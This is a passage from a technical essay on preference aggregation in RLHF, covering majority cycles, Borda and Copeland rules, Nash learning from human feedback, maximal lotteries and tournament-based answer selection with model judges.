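They also obtain a positive result by changing the data. If the differences between paired options are all the same size and spread evenly across every direction of the feature space, the ordinary fit with weighted sums satisfies Pareto optimality under some further assumptions, even for pairs that nobody compared. Pairwise majority consistency can still fail. Dong and colleagues credit Hollender and Kraiczy with a reweighted penalty that enforces both properties, but Hollender and Kraiczy present reweighting as a direction for further study. Real comparisons are far from evenly spread, so the positive result is better read as a reason to control which pairs go into the dataset.

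Pareto optimality matters less with hundreds of annotators, because they rarely all prefer the same response. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore treat written principles as the voters. If a developer judges responses by helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one response may well be better than another on all three, and a reward model that scores it lower is clearly wrong.

### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues reply to these criticisms that developers usually have at most one annotator label each pair. The recorded share for a pair is then either 0 or 1, so a response's Borda count is the number of responses it beat, which is its Copeland score. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) had already likened reward modelling to finding Copeland winners. Siththaranjan and colleagues' result covers the general case, of which single labels are the special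 case where the Copeland description fits.

When each pair has a single label and one response beats every other (a Condorcet winner), the fitted reward model ranks that response first. The response has won all its comparisons, so raising its score always lowers the penalty. This holds even if the developer sampled some pairs more often than others. For datasets with several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing each pair's labels with the majority label before training.

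With single labels, though, the winner in this result is the winner of the recorded labels, which may not be the response that most people prefer. In the example with five people and three colours, suppose one person, chosen at random separately for each pair, labels that pair. Red always beats green, and blue beats each of the other two with probability 0.6. So blue wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, red wins both of its own 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time. Red is slightly more likely than blue to come first, although blue is the group's Condorcet winner.

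The result also requires scores flexible enough to fit each label separately. A reward model has to generalise, so it cannot do this when the same disagreement recurs across thousands of similar prompts. Annotators choose red over blue in 40% of the relevant comparisons and blue over red in 60%. The model's best fit is then the same as if five people had labelled every pair, which again gives the Borda count. Single labels therefore explain less of RLHF's practical success than Xiao and colleagues claim. If the dataset holds only two responses to a prompt, the labelled winner is trivially a Condorcet winner, which is little evidence of how the model will rank a third response.

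Taking a majority verdict on each pair is a more substantial remedy. In the colours example, blue gets two wins, red one and green none, so blue comes first. But this method needs several labels per pair to work well. If 60% of people prefer one response, a majority of a three-person panel will prefer it only 65% of the time. The method also discards the size of each majority, so a vote of five to none counts the same as three to two. And if the reward model is a weighted sum of fixed features, Ge and colleagues' second impossibility result applies, because the verdicts record only which side had the majority.

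### How common are cycles?

How much this matters depends partly on how often majorities form cycles. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows, even with only three annotators. Later papers describe this result in different ways. Dong and colleagues, for example, say that the probability rises with the number of annotators rather than the number of responses.

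The simplest case has three annotators who each rank the responses completely at random. With three responses, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a majority cycle, or 5.6%. Even a very large number of annotators would raise this only to about 8.8%. Adding responses has a much larger effect. Sixteen responses contain 560 groups of three, and on average 31 of these would be cyclic. With 243 responses, the chance of at least one cycle is at least about 99%, because the responses can be divided into 81 separate groups of three whose rankings are independent of each other.

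Annotators don't rank responses completely at random, so Liu and colleagues also use a more general model named after R. Duncan Luce. Each response i has a positive weight λᵢ. An annotator picks each response first with probability proportional to its weight, then picks a second from the rest in the same way, and so on. If the weights stay within fixed limits, the probability of a cycle still approaches one as responses are added.

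In this model, cycles arise because there are few annotators. The probability that a random annotator ranks response i above response j is λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. With weights of 2 and 1, two thirds of a large population would prefer the first response, but the majority of a three-person panel would prefer the second 26% of the time. Several such errors can combine to form a cycle. If the weights all differ and the set of responses is fixed, adding annotators makes cycles disappear and brings the majority preferences into line with the order of the weights, so a reward model that smooths these cycles away is correcting noise.

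Lasting cycles require groups of people with different rankings, as when each third of a population holds a different one of the three noisy-neighbour rankings. Liu and colleagues simulated populations ranking three responses, with every mixture of the six possible rankings equally likely, and about 6% of the populations had cyclic majorities. Cycles should be rarer where most people agree on what makes an answer good, or differ only in how mild or tough an answer they prefer.

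Even when majority preferences form a cycle, a reward model may still rank the best response first, which is enough for a developer who only wants that response. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the first three of four responses form a cycle, with 51% preferring the first to the second, 51% preferring the second to the third, and 54% preferring the third to the first. The fourth beats each of them with a majority of between 51% and 53%. It also has the highest Borda count, so a reward model fitted equally to every pair ranks it first. The model then ranks the third response above the second and the second above the first, contradicting the majorities that prefer the first to the second and the second to the third.

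A large set of similar responses often lacks a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues show that, under the Luce model with three annotators, the chance that one exists falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses, so quadrupling the responses about halves it. With more annotators it falls faster, at a rate that approaches one over the number of responses. Like the limits for cycles, these apply when the number of annotators stays fixed as the number of responses grows.

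Liu and colleagues cite 2001 work by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence of cycles outside simulations. Dong and colleagues look for cycles less directly, by measuring how badly scores fit several real sets of preferences.

### Richer representations and conflicting comparisons

Dong and colleagues start from the fact that responses with the same embedding must get the same score. They compare a reward model's average penalty with the lowest possible one, which a model would reach if it knew the exact share of annotators behind every comparison. The excess splits into two parts:

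excess penalty = embedding loss + agreement cost.

The embedding loss measures the error that comes from treating different responses as identical. It is the KL divergence of the annotators' true preference shares from the averages of those shares over responses with the same embedding. The agreement cost is the KL divergence of these averages from the shares that the scores predict. The two parts add up exactly to the total.

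In the Condorcet cycle, the excess can be all embedding loss or all agreement cost, depending on the embedding. Suppose an embedding gives answers a and c the same features. One of them beats b by two to one and the other loses to b by two to one, so the averaged preference is an even split. Equal scores match that average exactly, so the agreement cost is zero and the whole excess, about 0.057 for each comparison between different answers, is embedding loss. An embedding that separates all three answers has no embedding loss, but the best scores are still equal, so the same 0.057 is agreement cost.

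Dong and colleagues show that as an embedding makes finer distinctions, the embedding loss cannot rise and a lower bound on the frequency of cycles among the averaged preferences cannot fall. They also derive a minimum for the agreement cost from that frequency. They conclude that the smallest and largest embeddings can both be worse than one in between.

The conclusion goes further than the argument supports. In the example, the finer embedding changed the type of error but not the total. A reward model with a finer embedding can always give equal scores to the responses that a coarser embedding merged, so its lowest achievable penalty cannot be higher than the coarser model's. If a larger embedding does worse in practice, the cause must be something else, such as limited data or incomplete training.

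The experiments used synthetic data and three real datasets: Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (people's rankings of types of sushi), and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot conversations). Pretrained language models supplied the embeddings for the real data. As embedding size increased, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate size.

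The changes in the two parts fit the theory, but the low point in the total needs another explanation, at least where each larger embedding keeps all the distinctions of the smaller ones, as in the experiments on synthetic data. For DPO, Dong and colleagues kept the trained policy fixed and averaged its implied scores over responses with the same embedding, rather than searching for the best scores at each embedding size. For reward models, they fitted a score to each group of merged responses by gradient descent, which may have stopped short of the best fit.

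The agreement cost can be positive even when there are no cycles. This happens when the majorities form a ranking but the frequencies do not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, as when two thirds of annotators favour the higher-ranked response in all three pairs. The results on Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench therefore show that a single score misses part of what people expressed, but not how much of that part is cyclic. Only MT-Bench concerns a language model's responses.

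Once a reward model can tell all the responses apart, a larger embedding cannot reduce the remaining loss of agreement, because the comparisons themselves conflict. A developer can still find out where the conflict lies. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to estimate a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. On the dataset that mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, the range revealed where the two instructions conflicted. When the researchers judged responses by the low end of the range, the model favoured far fewer of the harmful answers that users had obtained by tricking a chatbot.

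## Can a model be trained on collective preferences that form no ranking?

A developer can train a model directly on conflicting comparisons instead of reducing them to one score per response. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model. The preference model takes a prompt and two responses, y and y′, and estimates P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. Each pair gets its own estimate, so the estimates can form a cycle.

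A preference model also depends less on which pairs the annotators compared. With unlimited data, comparing a with b twice as often changes a reward model's scores, but not the preference model's estimate for any pair. Both models' estimates are still guesses for pairs that nobody compared.

These estimates do not by themselves single out a best response, so Munos and colleagues define the aim of training through a game. Two policies answer the same prompt, and each is paid the probability that a person prefers its response to the other's:

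P(π ≻ π′) = Σ π(y) π′(y′) P(y ≻ y′).

The sum runs over all pairs of responses, and a response has a probability of one half against itself. The two payoffs always add up to one, so whatever one policy gains the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with finitely many options has an equilibrium. An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time, on average, against any other policy. Von Neumann's theorem does not require transitive preferences, so the equilibrium exists even when majorities form a cycle.

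### The equilibrium of a cycle

In social choice theory, Germain Kreweras described the same object in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed its theory in 1984 under the name of maximal lotteries. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over options that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. The margin of x over y is the share of people who prefer x minus the share who prefer y. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the equilibrium of the game is a maximal lottery, provided an indifferent person counts as half a vote for each response.

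Suppose a large group of annotators judges the three noisy-neighbour answers. Answer a leads b by a margin of 0.1 (55% to 45%), b leads c by 0.2, and c leads a by 0.3. The maximal lottery returns a with probability 1/3, b with probability 1/2 and c with probability 1/6. Its expected margin against each answer is zero:

- Against a: 1/2 × (−0.1) + 1/6 × 0.3 = 0
- Against b: 1/3 × 0.1 + 1/6 × (−0.2) = 0
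- Against c: 1/3 × (−0.3) + 1/2 × 0.2 = 0

The mixture ties with each individual answer, so it also ties with every mixture of them. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Here the widest margin is between c and a, so b gets the highest probability.

These probabilities do not measure how well people like each answer. On average, b and c each win 52.5% of their comparisons with the other two answers, and a wins 45%. The Borda count therefore ties b with c and puts a last, as does a reward model fitted with equal weight on every pair. Yet the lottery returns answer a twice as often as c, because a beats b, which the lottery returns most often.

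An option's probability can also fall when the option gains support, which voting theorists call a failure of monotonicity. If more people come to prefer a to b, raising a's margin over b from 0.1 to 0.2, the probability of a falls from 1/3 to 2/7. The probability of c rises from 1/6 to 2/7, although nobody has changed their mind about c.

When one response beats all the others, the lottery always returns it. In the earlier colours example, it returns blue, while the reward model ranks red first. With the original three annotators, the lottery gives a, b and c a one-in-three chance each. Adding the clumsy draft d doesn't change those chances, but it moves c to the top of the Borda count.

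Halpern and colleagues warn that this protection covers exact copies but not near-copies, however close. Suppose 50.1% of people prefer a to b, so the lottery always returns a. If 50.1% prefer a slightly polished version of b to a, and a majority prefer the polished version to the original b, the lottery always returns the polished version.

Even without cycles, maximizing the share of comparisons won can favor a different policy than maximizing the average score. Suppose one policy always gives a response scoring 0, and another gives a response scoring 10 with probability 0.4 and one scoring −2 otherwise. The second policy has the higher average score, 2.8, but under the Bradley-Terry formula it wins only 47% of comparisons with the first. A policy that always gave the best response would do best on both measures, but limits on the policy can rule that out.

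### How training reaches the equilibrium

Training against a fixed score has a target that doesn't change, but in the game, the best policy depends on the opponent. A policy that always returns a loses to one that returns c, which loses to one that returns b, which loses to one that returns a. Training that only tries to beat the latest policy can cycle through these three policies forever.

Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm called Nash-MD, after mirror descent, a method that here updates a policy by multiplying its probabilities. It repeats two steps:

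1. Form an opponent by mixing the current policy with the reference model. The mixture multiplies the current policy's probability, raised to the power 1 − ητ, by the reference probability, raised to the power ητ, and rescales the results to add up to one.
2. Start from this opponent, multiply each response's probability by exp(η × its chance of beating the opponent), and rescale again.

The learning rate η sets the size of each update, and τ sets how strongly the update pulls the policy towards the reference model. In the cycle above, suppose the policy and the reference model both start with equal probabilities and η is 5. One update moves the policy's probabilities of a, b and c to about 0.28, 0.36 and 0.36. On the next update, b becomes more probable than c, because b beats c and c's probability has risen.

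The reference model appears because Munos and colleagues also penalise each policy for moving away from it, as RLHF does, with τ in the role of β. The penalised game always has exactly one equilibrium. The formula for the penalised optimum in RLHF shows what it looks like:

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp[P(y ≻ π\*)/τ].

P(y ≻ π\*) is the chance that y beats a response drawn from the equilibrium policy. Each response therefore has a numerical score again, but the score depends on the policy. With equal reference probabilities and a τ of 0.1, the equilibrium policy gives a, b and c probabilities of about 0.255, 0.416 and 0.329. With a τ of 0.01, the probabilities are about 0.299, 0.516 and 0.185. Answer c scores above a in the first case and below it in the second, although the annotators' preferences are the same. The scores rank the responses at each equilibrium, but the training is not based on a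 single social ranking.

Munos and colleagues prove that the latest Nash-MD policy converges to the penalised equilibrium when the algorithm can set each response's probability separately. For neural networks, they use an approximate version, which samples one response from the current policy and one from the opponent, then uses the preference model's estimate for that pair as the reward. In a variant called Nash-EMA, the opponent's parameters are a moving average of the policy's past parameters.

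*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes a method in which the policy's opponent can be set anywhere between the policy itself and the policy that produced the original dataset. An opponent closer to the dataset policy may make training steadier, but it ties the result more closely to the responses in that dataset.

Self-play preference optimisation (SPO), which Gokul Swamy and colleagues introduced in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, needs no separate opponent. *Jackpot!* sets out its steps:

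1. Sample several responses to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Score each response by its average probability of beating the others in the batch.
3. Use these scores as rewards for one round of reinforcement learning, then sample again.
4. At the end, return an equal mixture of all the policies from the successive rounds.

If a batch contains a, b and c once each, their Borda scores within the batch are 0.45, 0.525 and 0.525. If it contains a once and b twice, a scores 0.55 and each copy of b scores 0.475. Answer a scores higher when b is common, which stops b from taking over.

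The last step matters because the individual policies may keep cycling even as their average settles. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) notes that SPO's theoretical guarantee applies to the equal mixture of these policies. Storing every past policy takes a lot of storage when each is a large language model, and one of Nash-MD's main advantages is that it avoids this.

Recent work has focused on steadier updates and new settings. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) trains diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. It adds a second penalty that keeps each new policy close to the previous one, and it assumes that people's preferences depend only on the finished image. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) does not change the model's parameters. It samples N responses to a prompt and computes an equilibrium among them, using either a linear program or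 repeated mirror-descent updates. Both methods have the same theoretical bound on how far the result can be from equilibrium.

Comparing responses in pairs takes more computation than scoring them individually. A reward model scores 16 responses in 16 evaluations, but comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons. Progress is also harder to measure, because a policy always wins exactly half of its comparisons with itself, even if it has improved. To check whether training has reached an equilibrium, a developer has to look for the opponent that does best against the policy and measure how much that opponent wins by.

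### Experiments with colours and summaries

*Jackpot!* reports a direct test of the theory with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The prompt asked for a favourite colour, and the researchers simulated populations with known colour rankings. For each population, they drew 2,048 comparisons by picking two colours and a person at random. They then trained one copy of the model with RLHF and another with SPO, without penalising either for diverging from the reference model.

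| Simulated population | RLHF | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| Two people rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| The same people, without green | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three equal groups whose rankings form a cycle | Green almost always | Each colour about a third of the time |

These results match the theory, but the test was easy for SPO. It had only three possible answers, and SPO used the exact share of people in the dataset who preferred one colour to another, so it didn't have to learn a preference model that generalises to new responses. The researchers also drew a tenth of each SPO training batch evenly from the three colours. The RLHF result for the cycle also depended on leaving out the penalty, because without the penalty a little noise in training was enough to break the tie in favour of green.

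Munos and colleagues tested their method on a more realistic task, writing short summaries of Reddit posts. According to *Jackpot!*, their preference models agreed with human ratings more often than reward models did, and Nash-MD's summaries beat those from an RLHF baseline. PaLM 2, another language model, judged the summaries. The result is encouraging, but the improvement may have come from the more accurate preference model rather than from training towards an equilibrium. The summarisation task also does not show how often real disagreements form cycles.

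### When the preference model is inconsistent

The win probability is not the only possible payoff for the game. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace each preference share t with a payoff Ψ(t) and ask which choices of Ψ keep the equilibrium's good properties. They assume that no two responses tie. The game always returns a Condorcet winner, where there is one, if and only if

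Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2.

This is a mild requirement. The payoff only has to separate winning from losing, and a bigger majority need not earn more.

Without a Condorcet winner, Shi and colleagues ask that the policy stay within the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, the game guarantees this only when, in addition,

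Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2).

A response must therefore gain from winning exactly what its rival loses. The plain share t meets this condition, and so does the log-odds, log[t/(1 − t)]. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equals the difference in scores, so the game with that payoff reduces to maximising average reward. In the cycle with margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the log-odds payoff gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.33, 0.51 and 0.16, almost the same as before. A payoff that counts every majority simply as a win, whatever its size, gives each answer one chance in three. (It is not continuous at 1/2, but Shi and colleagues show that it stays within the Smith set too.)

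The symmetry condition matters in practice because a learned preference model may violate it. For example, if the network is biased towards the response that comes second in its input, its estimates for y against y′ and for y′ against y may not add up to one. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use have no safeguard against this.

In a numerical version of their argument, three responses form a cycle, each beating the next by 60% to 40%, and all three beat a fourth response by 51% to 49%. Suppose the preference model gives the winner of each 60–40 pair a payoff of 0.52 and the loser 0.30, and gives the fourth response 0.45 against each of the other three. The model still predicts the winner of every pair correctly. But an even mixture of the first three responses earns (0.50 + 0.52 + 0.30)/3 = 0.44 against itself, while the fourth response earns 0.45 against that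 mixture. The policy that maximises its worst-case payoff therefore always returns the fourth response, which loses to all the others.

A developer can prevent this by running the preference model on both orders of each pair and averaging the first estimate with one minus the second. This doubles the number of evaluations but guarantees that the two probabilities add up to one.

Staying within the Smith set does not rule out choosing a response that everyone considers worse than another. The clumsy draft d is such a response, and it is in the set.

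### When a bare majority takes everything

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects the diversity of people's preferences better than RLHF does. In their example, preferences among three responses form a nearly even cycle. A small shift in the population makes RLHF switch from always giving one response to always giving another, while the equilibrium probabilities change only slightly.

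The lottery's probabilities change gradually while the preferences form a cycle, but they can jump when the cycle breaks. In the cycle with margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the lottery approaches 40% for a and 60% for b as a's lead over b shrinks toward zero. If a few more people then come to prefer b, so that b narrowly beats a, b becomes a Condorcet winner and its probability jumps to 100%.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, using an example with two responses. Without a penalty, if 50.1% of people prefer one response, both RLHF and the game always return it. With a penalty, the probability of returning a response rises more gradually with the share of people who prefer it. With equal reference probabilities and a τ of 0.1, the equilibrium returns a response about 52.5% of the time if 51% of people prefer it, and about 73% of the time if 60%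 do. But these proportions depend on τ as well as on people's preferences.

Kim and colleagues propose a condition called population-proportional alignment, which requires a response's probability to be at least some positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first. In the colours example, two of the five people rank red first, so red must have a positive probability, but the maximal lottery gives it none. They pair this condition with a limit on how far a group can raise its favourite's probability by misreporting its preferences.

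Random dictatorship picks a person at random and returns their favourite answer, so the probability of each answer equals the share of people who rank it first. A developer who knows only what share of people prefer each answer in each pair cannot carry it out, because those shares don't determine the first choices. Suppose half of a population ranks the answers a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a. Every pair is evenly split, and the favourites are a and c. If the halves instead rank them b, a, c and c, a, b, every pair is still evenly split, but the favourites are b and c.

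Pairwise shares limit how many people can rank each response first. Everyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to every other response, so its share of first choices cannot exceed its lowest pairwise share. In the cycle with margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the upper limits are 35% for a, 45% for b and 40% for c. Kim and colleagues work out which sets of first-choice shares are compatible with the data and build a policy close to them. A policy with probabilities proportional to the limits, for instance, would return a, b and c about 29%, 38% and 33% of the time. For the colours, it would return blue 60% of the time and red 40%, exactly their shares of first choices. Kim and colleagues also provide a way to shift the policy gradually from such proportions towards the Condorcet winner.

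Xiao and colleagues suggest three other criteria for the distribution that training should produce. Two, preference matching and preference equivalence, are meant to preserve the ratios between people's preferences where possible. For example, if 60% of people prefer *a* to *b*, a policy choosing between them should return *a* 60% of the time. The third, group preference matching, requires fairness between subgroups even when preferences are cyclic. They find that RLHF satisfies the first two criteria but not the third.

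Under RLHF, the policy's odds of returning a instead of b equal the odds that a person prefers a to b if preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, the reference policy gives a and b equal probability, and the KL penalty coefficient β is 1.

Preference matching conflicts with always choosing the Condorcet winner. If 60% of people prefer one of two responses, that response is the Condorcet winner, but a preference-matching policy returns it only 60% of the time. Shi and colleagues prove more generally that no smooth payoff that a model could learn guarantees a unique equilibrium equal to the preference-matching policy, even when preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model.

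The value of proportional answers depends on the prompt. When the question is one of taste or politics, they give minority views a share of the answers over many conversations. But they would also make a language model repeat a common factual mistake in proportion to the number of people who believe it. Kim and colleagues' condition also depends only on first choices, so a compromise that everyone ranks second could get zero probability.

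When a policy picks among several answers at random, it can give a user one that most people like less than another. In the cycle, a user who asks once has a one-in-three chance of getting answer a, although 65% of people prefer c to a.

### Does this escape Arrow's theorem?

The economists Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt showed in 2020 that Arrow-style conditions can be compatible when a group compares probability distributions instead of single options. According to the summary in *Jackpot!*, exactly one rule satisfies independence, a Pareto condition and anonymity under certain assumptions about preferences. Anonymity means treating everyone alike, which is a stronger condition than having no dictator. The rule prefers one distribution to another when the first has a positive expected majority margin over the second. The distributions that no other distribution beats are called maximal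 lotteries.

*Jackpot!* describes the output of this rule as a ranking, but it is not a social ordering. When each distribution puts all its probability on one answer, the cycle comes back, with a above b, b above c and c above a. Brandl and Brandt avoid Arrow's impossibility by changing what he required:

- Collective preference need not be transitive. It must instead be continuous, so that small changes in the probabilities never reverse a strict preference, and convex, so that if a group prefers p to q it also prefers any mixture of the two to q. These properties guarantee that some distribution is unbeaten.
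- People may rank the options in any way, but their rankings must determine how they compare distributions. Each person prefers whichever distribution is more likely to produce the better option when one option is drawn from each.
- Independence applies to distributions over a menu. The collective preference between them depends only on people's preferences between distributions over that menu.

The assumption about people is the hardest to accept. Suppose an annotator considers one answer good, another adequate and a third dangerous. The assumption requires them to prefer a 51% chance of the good answer and a 49% chance of the dangerous one to getting the adequate one for certain, because the gamble is slightly more likely to turn out better than worse. Many annotators would choose the adequate answer instead.

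In return, the group's choices among distributions become consistent. Suppose the group accepts a distribution from a set if nothing in the set beats it. Removing other distributions cannot make it unacceptable, so contraction consistency holds. If nothing in either of two sets beats a distribution, nothing in their union does, so expansion consistency also holds. The distribution remains unbeaten even if the group may mix distributions from the two sets, because its expected margin against a mixture is an average of its margins against the distributions being mixed.

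The consistency does not extend to the answers themselves. The maximal lottery always returns a from a menu of only a and b, but it returns b half the time when c is added. The colours experiment did not reveal this because blue is the Condorcet winner with or without green. A developer who trains on all three answers and then filters out c gets a policy that returns a 40% of the time and b 60%. Training without c would have given one that always returns a.

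## Can an answer be selected by comparisons alone?

Best-of-n can also work without scores if a judge compares the sampled answers two at a time. The judge is usually a preference model or a language model instructed to compare answers, and its verdicts may not fit a ranking.

Comparing answers directly is sometimes more accurate than scoring each one alone. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained preference models and Bradley-Terry reward models on the same dataset and measured how often each identified the better of two responses. With ordinary training, the preference model did better when both started from Gemma-2-9B (81.2% against 79.1%) or Qwen2.5-7B (78.2% against 72.7%), but the reward model did better with the smaller Gemma-2-2B (65.5% against 53.8%).

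### From verdicts to a winner

A sequential scan, the knockout from the earlier examples, compares each winner with the next answer. Single elimination pairs off the answers, drops the losers, and repeats until one remains. A round robin compares every pair and returns the answer with the most wins, which is the Copeland rule applied to the judge's verdicts.

Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, also tried two intermediate formats. Double elimination drops an answer after its second loss. A Swiss tournament runs a fixed number of rounds, each pairing answers with similar records.

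| Selector | Comparisons for n answers | n = 8 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential scan | n − 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Single elimination | n − 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Swiss | (n/2) × log₂ n, with the logarithm rounded up | 12 | 32 |
| Double elimination | 2n − 2 or 2n − 1 | 14 or 15 | 30 or 31 |
| Round robin | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 |

The scan is the slowest of these methods relative to the number of comparisons it makes, because each comparison has to wait for the one before. Single elimination among 16 answers takes four rounds, and a round robin can run all its comparisons at the same time.

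One comparison may take several calls to a model. Guan and Du decide each match by a vote of five "verifiers", which are copies of a language model prompted to judge different aspects, such as logical soundness or factual accuracy. Each verifier compares the two answers in both orders, because language models often favour an answer for its position. When GPT-5-mini compared solutions by GPT-5.2, for instance, it chose the one shown first only about a third of the time. Single elimination among eight answers therefore takes 70 calls, and a round robin would take 280.

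A judge can also read all the answers at once and name the best in a single call. The prompt then has to hold every answer, and the order in which they appear still affects the choice. Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025), in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*, note that language models asked to rank a whole list often omit, repeat or invent items. Asking only for the best item removes most opportunities for those mistakes.

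If one answer beats every other in direct comparison, the scan, single elimination and the round robin all return it, because it never loses a match and no other answer can win as many. This holds however inconsistent the judge's verdicts on the other answers are, so finding such a winner does not require ranking the rest.

### When the verdicts form a cycle

Suppose the judge prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. A scan that starts with a and b keeps a and then returns c. A scan that starts with b and c keeps b and returns a, and one that starts with a and c keeps c and returns b. The answer compared last always wins, because each answer loses to only one other, and the winner of the first comparison has not yet been compared with that one.

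The scan's record isn't enough to tell whether the three answers form a cycle. After b has beaten c and a has beaten b, the scan stops without comparing a with c. If a would beat c, then a is the clear winner, and if a would lose, the answers form a cycle. *Soft Tournament Equilibrium* (Alqithami, 2026) uses these same two possibilities to show what missing comparisons leave open. Single elimination with three answers also leaves one pair uncompared. One answer skips the first round, and that answer wins if the three form a cycle.

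A round robin includes the third comparison and ends in a three-way tie, with one win each. The developer still has to pick an answer, perhaps at random, but now knows that the verdicts favour none of them. Any choice violates contraction consistency, as the cyclical dessert chooser's did.

The selectors differ more when the menu also includes the clumsy draft d and a majority of the three annotators decides each comparison. Answer a beats b, b beats c and d, c beats a and d, and d beats only a. Of the 24 possible orders for a scan, b wins in ten, a and c in six each, and d in two. Single elimination never returns d, because the winner among four answers needs two wins and d can get only one. In the round robin, b and c get two wins each, and a and d get one each.

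In single elimination with a full bracket of n answers, the winner must win log₂ n matches, while the last answer in a scan needs to win only one. This difference matters when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose only one of eight answers is correct, and the judge gets each of that answer's matches right 87.9% of the time, with independent errors. Single elimination selects the correct answer 68% of the time. A scan selects it 88% of the time if it comes last and 41% if it comes first, with an average of 59% over random orders. Both methods make seven comparisons, so a developer has little reason to use a scan unless the answers arrive one at a time.

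### A guarantee that survives cycles

Hanneke and colleagues propose finding an acceptable answer with a round robin, which compares every pair of answers and selects the one with the most wins. By a short lemma, this winner is acceptable if the menu contains at least one acceptable answer and the judge always picks an acceptable answer over an unacceptable one. It doesn't matter how the judge decides the other comparisons.

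To prove this, let B be the number of unacceptable answers. Each acceptable answer beats all B unacceptable ones, so it has at least B wins. Each unacceptable answer loses to every acceptable one, so it can beat only the other B − 1 unacceptable answers. Every acceptable answer therefore has more wins than every unacceptable one.

Suppose the model drafts two more answers about the noisy neighbour: f suggests cutting the neighbour's power cable, and g suggests anonymous threats. Answers a, b and c still form a cycle, but each also beats f and g, giving it three wins. Answers f and g have at most one win each, so the selector can return any of the three leaders.

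The verdicts in this example fit no ranking of the five answers, yet the selection still succeeds. The judge only has to separate the acceptable answers from the unacceptable ones. That division is a coarse ordering, with the acceptable answers tied above the unacceptable ones, so the lemma still requires some order. It doesn't guarantee which acceptable answer is selected. A developer who wants an excellent answer can apply the lemma with "excellent" in place of "acceptable", but then the judge must reliably tell excellent answers from good ones. To guarantee the single best answer, the judge must get all n − 1 comparisons involving that answer right. The judge's verdicts need to match a full ranking only if the developer wants the guarantee at every possible cut-off.

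The guarantee also holds for a scan or a single-elimination bracket, which need far fewer comparisons than a round robin. If the judge correctly prefers the acceptable answer in every mixed pair, an acceptable answer can lose only to another acceptable answer, so the final winner must be acceptable.

A round robin's extra comparisons help when the judge makes a mistake. Suppose only one of eight answers is acceptable, and the judge wrongly prefers one of the bad answers to it. In single elimination, the acceptable answer is eliminated if it meets that rival. In a round robin, it still wins its other six matches. If the matches between bad answers are coin flips and ties are broken at random, the acceptable answer comes first about 89% of the time.

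Some tolerance of this kind is necessary because the lemma's condition is hard to meet. With four acceptable and four unacceptable answers, there are 16 mixed pairs. A judge that gets each pair right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all 16 right on only 19% of menus.

Hanneke and colleagues also give a case in which learning to compare answers is easier than learning to label them. For example, suppose a shorter answer is acceptable whenever a longer one is, but the maximum acceptable length varies unpredictably from prompt to prompt. A model that labels single answers as acceptable or not cannot predict the limit for a new prompt, so it may accept both candidates or reject both. A model that always prefers the shorter answer will choose correctly whenever exactly one of the two is acceptable. A score that falls with length would work equally well, so the example shows an advantage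 over yes-or-no labels, but not over numerical scores.

### How good are model judges?

Guan and Du measured how often a verifier's preferences among three answers were transitive. The lowest figure was 89.2%, for GPT-5-mini judging how solutions handle edge cases, and the highest was 97.5%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash judging logical soundness. These figures are less impressive given that a judge who flipped a coin for every pair would be transitive in 75% of triples, because only two of the eight possible outcomes form a cycle. Eight answers contain 56 triples, so even at 95% transitivity, a set of eight would typically contain about three cyclic triples.

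The figures also describe individual verifiers, while a majority vote of five decides each match. These majority votes could be less transitive than the individual verifiers' judgments, as with the three annotators, or more transitive if voting cancels out random errors.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Foster (2026) found transitivity at or near 100% when twelve models chose between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had two attributes, an expected return and a measure of risk, so consistency is much easier than with long written answers. Alqithami cites 2025 work by Xu and colleagues that found non-transitive judgments in evaluations of language models.

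Accuracy on mixed pairs, where one answer is correct and the other is wrong, is a more useful measure than transitivity. A judge that always prefers the longer answer is transitive but may be wrong every time, and by the lemma, cycles among equally correct answers do no harm. Guan and Du report that on mixed pairs the verifiers' majority preferred the correct solution in 78.4% to 92.3% of matches, depending on the task and on the model that wrote the solutions.

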